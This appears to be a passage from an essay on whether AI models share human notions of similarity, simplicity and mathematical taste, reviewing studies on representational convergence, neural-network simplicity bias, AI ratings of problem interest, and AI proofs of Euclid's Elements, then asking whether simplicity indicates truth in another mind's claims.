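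Huh and colleagues tested whether image models and language models treat the same things as similar, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 others that an image model treated as most similar, and the 10 captions that a language model treated as most similar to the picture's own caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the same 10 pictures. If three did, the score was 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether to regard this as strong agreement. They also acknowledged that models might converge because researchers prefer to build systems that resemble people.

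Koepke and colleagues found that much of the agreement came from using few pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have hardly any other cars to match. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the score for the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more to choose from, an image model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The agreement remained stable when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest 10 items. The models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

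Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can appear more alike than they are. Models that represent each item with a longer list of numbers can appear more similar even when they are unrelated. Models with more layers offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues found that most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, although the models still agreed about which items were near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that some agreement about the overall arrangement survives such a correction but weakens considerably under stricter measures of distance.

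The trend that Huh and colleagues found persists. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models with detailed human-written captions. Models that did better on a test of general knowledge agreed more with an image model (a correlation of 0.66), but scores on a test of mathematical reasoning had no significant correlation with agreement. Agreement between an image model and a language model peaked just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

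All these models learned from material made by people, who chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. Because the models share this source, their agreement is weak evidence that a mind with a different history would form the same categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. Despite their shared source, models trained on pictures and those trained on text still differ in detail, which gives Rescher's view some support.

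### What neural networks find simple

A neural network can usually fit its training data in a huge number of ways, and researchers have asked which are most likely. Sterkenburg discusses an experiment, published by Mingard and colleagues in 2025, on networks that answer yes or no to a set of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 ways to assign answers to them. Mingard and colleagues set the networks' adjustable numbers at random and recorded which assignment, or function, each network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. Each extra bit in the compressed list of a function's answers made that function roughly half as likely.

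This bias could help explain why networks often do well on data they weren't trained on. Huh and colleagues also suggest that it pushes models towards the same representations, because a shared bias towards simple solutions leaves large networks with fewer solutions to converge on.

Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a widely used compression method, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg objects that this doesn't connect the networks' bias with a universal standard of simplicity. Every prediction method favours short descriptions in some code, because anyone can design a code that gives short descriptions to whatever outcomes the method assigns high probability. The experiment is informative because people had already found this particular code useful for real data. It shows that the networks' bias partly overlaps with a standard people use, but researchers still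 have to find out which problems that bias suits.

The overlap has limits, because a rule that is simple for a person to state can be difficult for a neural network to learn. One example is the rule "answer yes if an odd number of the inputs are yes". A programmer can write it in one line, but when there are many inputs it is very hard for networks to learn from examples in the usual way, because changing any one input reverses the answer.

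### Which problems are interesting

A mathematician's taste also affects which problems seem worth solving. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people with some experience of college mathematics and twelve language models rate the same problems for interest and difficulty, from 0 to 100. Most were problems from American school competitions or variations on them.

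The models predicted people's average ratings of interest fairly well. The models' ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in those averages across problems, depending on the model. When Mishra and colleagues randomly split the people into two groups, one group's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted the average ratings about as well as another group of people did.

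The resemblance was weaker in other respects. People often disagreed about a problem, while most models gave much the same rating each time. For models that reason at length before answering, ratings of difficulty accounted for at least 90% of the variation in ratings of interest, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much features such as a simple and elegant statement add to a problem's interest. Their answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models chose only one or two of the possible answers for each feature, even when the researchers asked them 50 times.

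People and models may therefore agree on average ratings for different reasons. Their agreement also didn't carry over reliably to new problems written by language models. Even the model whose ratings were closest to people's had a correlation with them of only 0.34, which was not statistically significant. The sets of problems were small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems might do better.

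### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reasoning more directly in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They asked AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. For each one, a model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite, including Euclid's definitions, postulates, common notions (his general axioms) and earlier propositions. It did not receive Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted it once each.

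The researchers compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid. They measured overlap by dividing the number of items that both proofs cite by the number that at least one of them cites:

overlap = items cited in both proofs / items cited in either proof

The average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus, but only about 0.37 between Opus and Euclid. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. Li and colleagues describe the AI style as "building from the ground up".

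Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme example. It states that if A is to B as C is to D, then A + B is to B as C + D is to D. Euclid assumes this is false and uses three earlier propositions to derive a contradiction. Opus proved it directly from the definition of equal ratios, so the two proofs had no citations in common.

The 0.68 measures one model's consistency with itself, while the 0.37 compares that model with one human author. Two mathematicians working separately might also have an overlap of 0.37. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one human baseline. Several mathematicians would have to prove the same propositions under the same rules to show whether there is an AI style or only a style different from Euclid's.

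The rules for citation matter too. Each model had to list everything it used, but Euclid and his editors left many definitions and axioms unstated. Suppose Euclid cites four earlier propositions, and two AI proofs use exactly the same argument as his but also list the same four definitions. The overlap between the AI proofs is then 1, while their overlap with Euclid is only 0.5. Half of the AI citations are to foundations, and none of Euclid's are.

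The totals that Li and colleagues report suggest that this effect is large. Divided by the number of propositions, they give the following averages.

| Citations per proof | Euclid | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, postulates and common notions | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Earlier propositions | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Opus cited far more foundations than Euclid did, but it also cited more earlier propositions, so on average the foundations added to established results rather than replacing them. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, and the instruction made almost no difference. They take this as evidence that the style is hard to change, but a model that followed the instruction would still have had to list every definition it used.

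Some of the difference between the models' proofs and Euclid's is real. An AI judge, whose verdicts two experts partly checked, found that about 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's main steps at a different level of detail, while 27% took another route. Even counting only citations of earlier propositions, the models tended to cite from further back in the book than Euclid did. But the models also differed from each other. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route from Euclid in 7% of its proofs and GPT-6 Astra in 35%, so AI models probably don't share a single style.

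### Sharing our taste and being right

GPT-6 Astra departed from Euclid's route more often than the other models, and the researchers' checks found no errors in its proofs. So another mind can argue differently from us and still be right. Whether it shares our taste is a separate question from whether our taste helps us pick out the truths in its work. The second question turns on the likelihood ratio of simplicity, which is how often that mind's true claims look simple to us divided by how often its false claims do. These invented figures show that the ratio can be high or low whether or not the mind shares our taste.

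| The other mind | True claims that look simple to us | False claims that look simple to us | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares our taste and drops claims that fail its tests | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Shares our taste and makes everything look simple | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Has another taste, but its truths are simpler in our terms | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| Has another taste, and its truths are no simpler in our terms | 5% | 5% | 1 |

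A language model that learned to write what people like could belong in the second row, where a shared taste makes simplicity useless as evidence. The third row is possible because a mind can produce simple truths without caring about simplicity. One example is the program that found a simpler way to entangle particles.

Goodman's argument alone can't establish that our sense of simplicity stops indicating truth in the work of other minds. That conclusion also requires that whatever connects simplicity with truth in human work be missing from theirs, and whether it is missing depends on what the connection is.

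An inflexible hypothesis keeps its statistical advantage in every language, because translating a hypothesis doesn't change the probability it gives to the observations. If an alien's theory rules out most possible outcomes and its predictions come true, the theory gains support even if we find it ugly. This advantage can't help us choose between green and grue, because both hypotheses correctly predicted the color of every emerald observed so far.

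Perhaps true theories look simple to us because evolution and science have fitted our concepts to the world. If so, another mind's true claims about the same things should often look simple once we translate them. This is much less likely where we lack suitable concepts. Suppose we need 10,000 bits of definitions before we can state any of an alien's theories about ocean currents. A true theory that adds 100 bits and a false one that adds 300 will then both look very complicated, and we will hardly notice that the true one is simpler.

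A taste that scientists learned from past successes, as in aesthetic induction, should work best on problems like those they have already solved, whoever proposes the solution. The remaining connection, between elegance and care, depends entirely on the author and is weak for AI systems that polish everything they write.

In some fields, researchers can directly measure how strongly simplicity indicates that an AI system's claims are correct. They could ask mathematicians to rate several hundred of a system's proofs for simplicity before a proof checker tests them, then compare the ratings of the valid and invalid proofs. They would need to repeat this for each kind of system, because models can differ in style as widely as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did.
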